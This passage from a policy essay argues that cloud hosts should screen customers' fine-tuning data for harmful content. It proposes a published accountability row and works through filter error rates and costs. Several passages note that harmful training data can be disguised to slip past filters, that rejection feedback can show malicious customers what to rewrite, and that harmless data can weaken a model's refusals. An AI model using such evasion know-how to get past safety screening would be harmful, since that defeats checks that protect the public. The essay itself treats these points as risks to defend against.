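A defender of the current division would first argue that customers understand their training data better than a filter can. The parcel company knows that the abusive messages came from real complaints and that the calm replies follow its own policy, while a filter can process only the words. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, the article that compares customers to drivers, recommends that customers control what they put into an AI system and use human judgement to check what comes out. The customer's staff are the obvious people to provide that judgement.

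But the parcel company didn't use its advantage, because nobody there read the file. Context matters most in borderline cases, and an employee's threat to hurt a customer is not borderline. If an example's purpose is unclear, the host can ask. Knowing what is in the dataset is also no protection when the cloud customer intends harm, as when someone has collected instructions for defrauding pensioners.

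Confidentiality is a more practical concern. A hospital that tunes a model on patient records wants as few people as possible to see them, and hosts compete for such customers by promising privacy. Nscale promised each organisation isolated storage, and Microsoft makes comparable promises for the models in its catalogue. A host that announced it would inspect every file might lose customers to one that didn't.

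These promises limit who receives the data and what they may do with it, but they allow an automated check. Microsoft runs its check in a private workspace and stores only the verdict. Confidentiality is harder to protect when a customer disputes a rejection, because a person may then have to read the disputed lines. A hospital would have reason to worry about this, since records of injuries and self-harm could easily set off a filter. The customer could decide whether to show the lines or withdraw the file. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to limit how a host screens data, but not to skip screening.

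Defenders can also point out that customers are already accountable under their contracts. A host can suspend a customer that breaks its rules, and suspension works best when the model can't leave the host's servers. Microsoft doesn't let customers download tuned models from its catalogue, so closing an account should end the use of the model. Nscale let customers export theirs, so a suspended customer could have kept using its model elsewhere.

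Contracts of this kind make the customer answerable to the host, but don't make the host answerable to anyone for failing to look at the file. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers use their standard agreements to keep control of a service while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through it. This resembles ownership without liability, which Nissenbaum describes as a barrier to accountability. Suspension also usually comes after the harm, and the public may never hear about it. A person threatened by the parcel company's chatbot wouldn't necessarily learn whether the host had done anything.

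The remaining objection is that screening works badly. It can block legitimate work, as it did with Ayala's classifier. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* said that OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset for its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. The customer had also checked the file with OpenAI's public tool at a very strict setting and found nothing. Screening can also miss harmful data that people have disguised to get past the filter.

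Even a good filter would attract complaints. Suppose a host runs 10,000 jobs, 1% of which contain harmful data, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly rejects 2% of the others. The filter would reject 90 harmful jobs and 198 harmless ones.

| | Harmful files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Rejected | 90 | 198 |
| Accepted | 10 | 9,702 |

The filter stops 90 harmful jobs, but 198 of its 288 rejections, or 69%, are mistakes. If only 0.1% of the files were harmful, the filter would stop nine harmful jobs and about 200 harmless ones, so 96% of its rejections would be mistakes. A host should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of wrongdoing. The value of screening depends heavily on how common harmful files are and how often the filter errs. Hosts are best placed to measure both, but none in the table has published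 either figure.

Disguised data weakens the case for relying on a filter alone. A filter can still usefully warn careless customers, who haven't disguised their data, and a post-training evaluation can catch some of what the filter misses. But an imperfect filter gives the host an excuse. Cooper and colleagues note that companies can dismiss the errors of machine-learning systems as unavoidable, much as programmers once dismissed bugs. Publishing the filter's expected error rate would make that excuse harder to use. If a host said that its filter missed about 10% of harmful test files and an auditor found that it missed 40%, the host would have to explain the difference.

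### A row that a host could publish

A host could deal with much of this in one row of its responsibility table. The draft below follows CoSAI's principle of naming exactly one accountable party for each activity.

| Activity | Who does it | Stage | Harms covered | Result | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data for harmful content | The host, with an automated filter. The customer explains the purpose of disputed examples. | After upload and before training, for every job and every model | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, fraud and other crimes, and malicious software | The job stops free of charge. The customer receives the categories and line numbers and can appeal to a person. Repeated failures lead to a review of the account. | The customer, after each check. An independent auditor, who sees the thresholds and tests the filter. The public, through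 yearly totals and the auditor's findings. |

The host would judge each example by the answer it trains the model to give, so the parcel company would keep its 40 calm replies and lose only the ten threats. If the host also trained models on the prompts, as Nscale did by default, it would have to judge those too. The row covers open-weight models because a badly tuned Llama would be no safer for the parcel company's customers than a badly tuned GPT-4o. Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without triggering any filter, so the table would need a separate row for post-training evaluation.

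The last column would improve public accountability the most, because the auditor would take complaints from people outside the contract and the host would commit to publicly answering the auditor's findings. This follows Thompson's advice to separate conflicting duties, though the separation would be weak if the host chose and paid the auditor. A regulator would be a stronger forum, but a host can't create one.

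Computing power would probably be a small part of the cost. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. If the filter reads the file once and the training makes *E* passes through it, then

screening cost ÷ training cost ≈ *F* ÷ (3 × *N* × *E*)

where *F* is the number of parameters in the filter and *N* the number in the model being tuned. A filter with 1 billion parameters, used before five passes of training on a model with 8 billion, would add 1/120 to the computation, or less than 1%. A filter as large as the model, used before a single pass, would add a third.

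Human reviewers would cost more. If customers appealed half of the 288 rejections in the earlier example and each appeal took 30 minutes, the host would need 72 hours of staff time for every 10,000 jobs. Microsoft or Google could afford that. A smaller host could use a free classifier such as Llama Guard for the filter, but it might struggle to find reviewers who could judge medical or legal data in several languages.

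Openness also helps people who want to evade the check. Line numbers would let the parcel company repair its file in minutes, but they would also show a malicious customer which examples to rewrite. The draft row therefore lets only the host and the auditor see the thresholds, and it sends repeated failures to a person. Neither measure would stop a patient person who opened several accounts.

*Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how record-keeping meant to support accountability can reshape oversight. A host that published only the number of jobs it had stopped might make its filter stricter to look vigilant, while one that published only successful appeals might make it too lenient. The yearly totals should therefore include both, together with the auditor's test results. The level of detail should also depend on the audience, since the parcel company needs line numbers and a journalist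 needs totals that reveal nobody's data.

Legal risk may be the drawback that hosts care about most. A regulator or an injured person can quote a published commitment, but can do much less with "may" and "might". Checking also makes a host aware of harmful files, which makes it harder to justify doing nothing about them. This legal risk gives the host a reason to stay silent, but it is also most of the row's value to the person whom the chatbot threatened.

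A host that found all of this too expensive could still publish the row, at almost no cost, with "nobody" listed as doing the screening. This would not directly protect anyone, but the parcel company would then know that it had to read its chats before uploading them.
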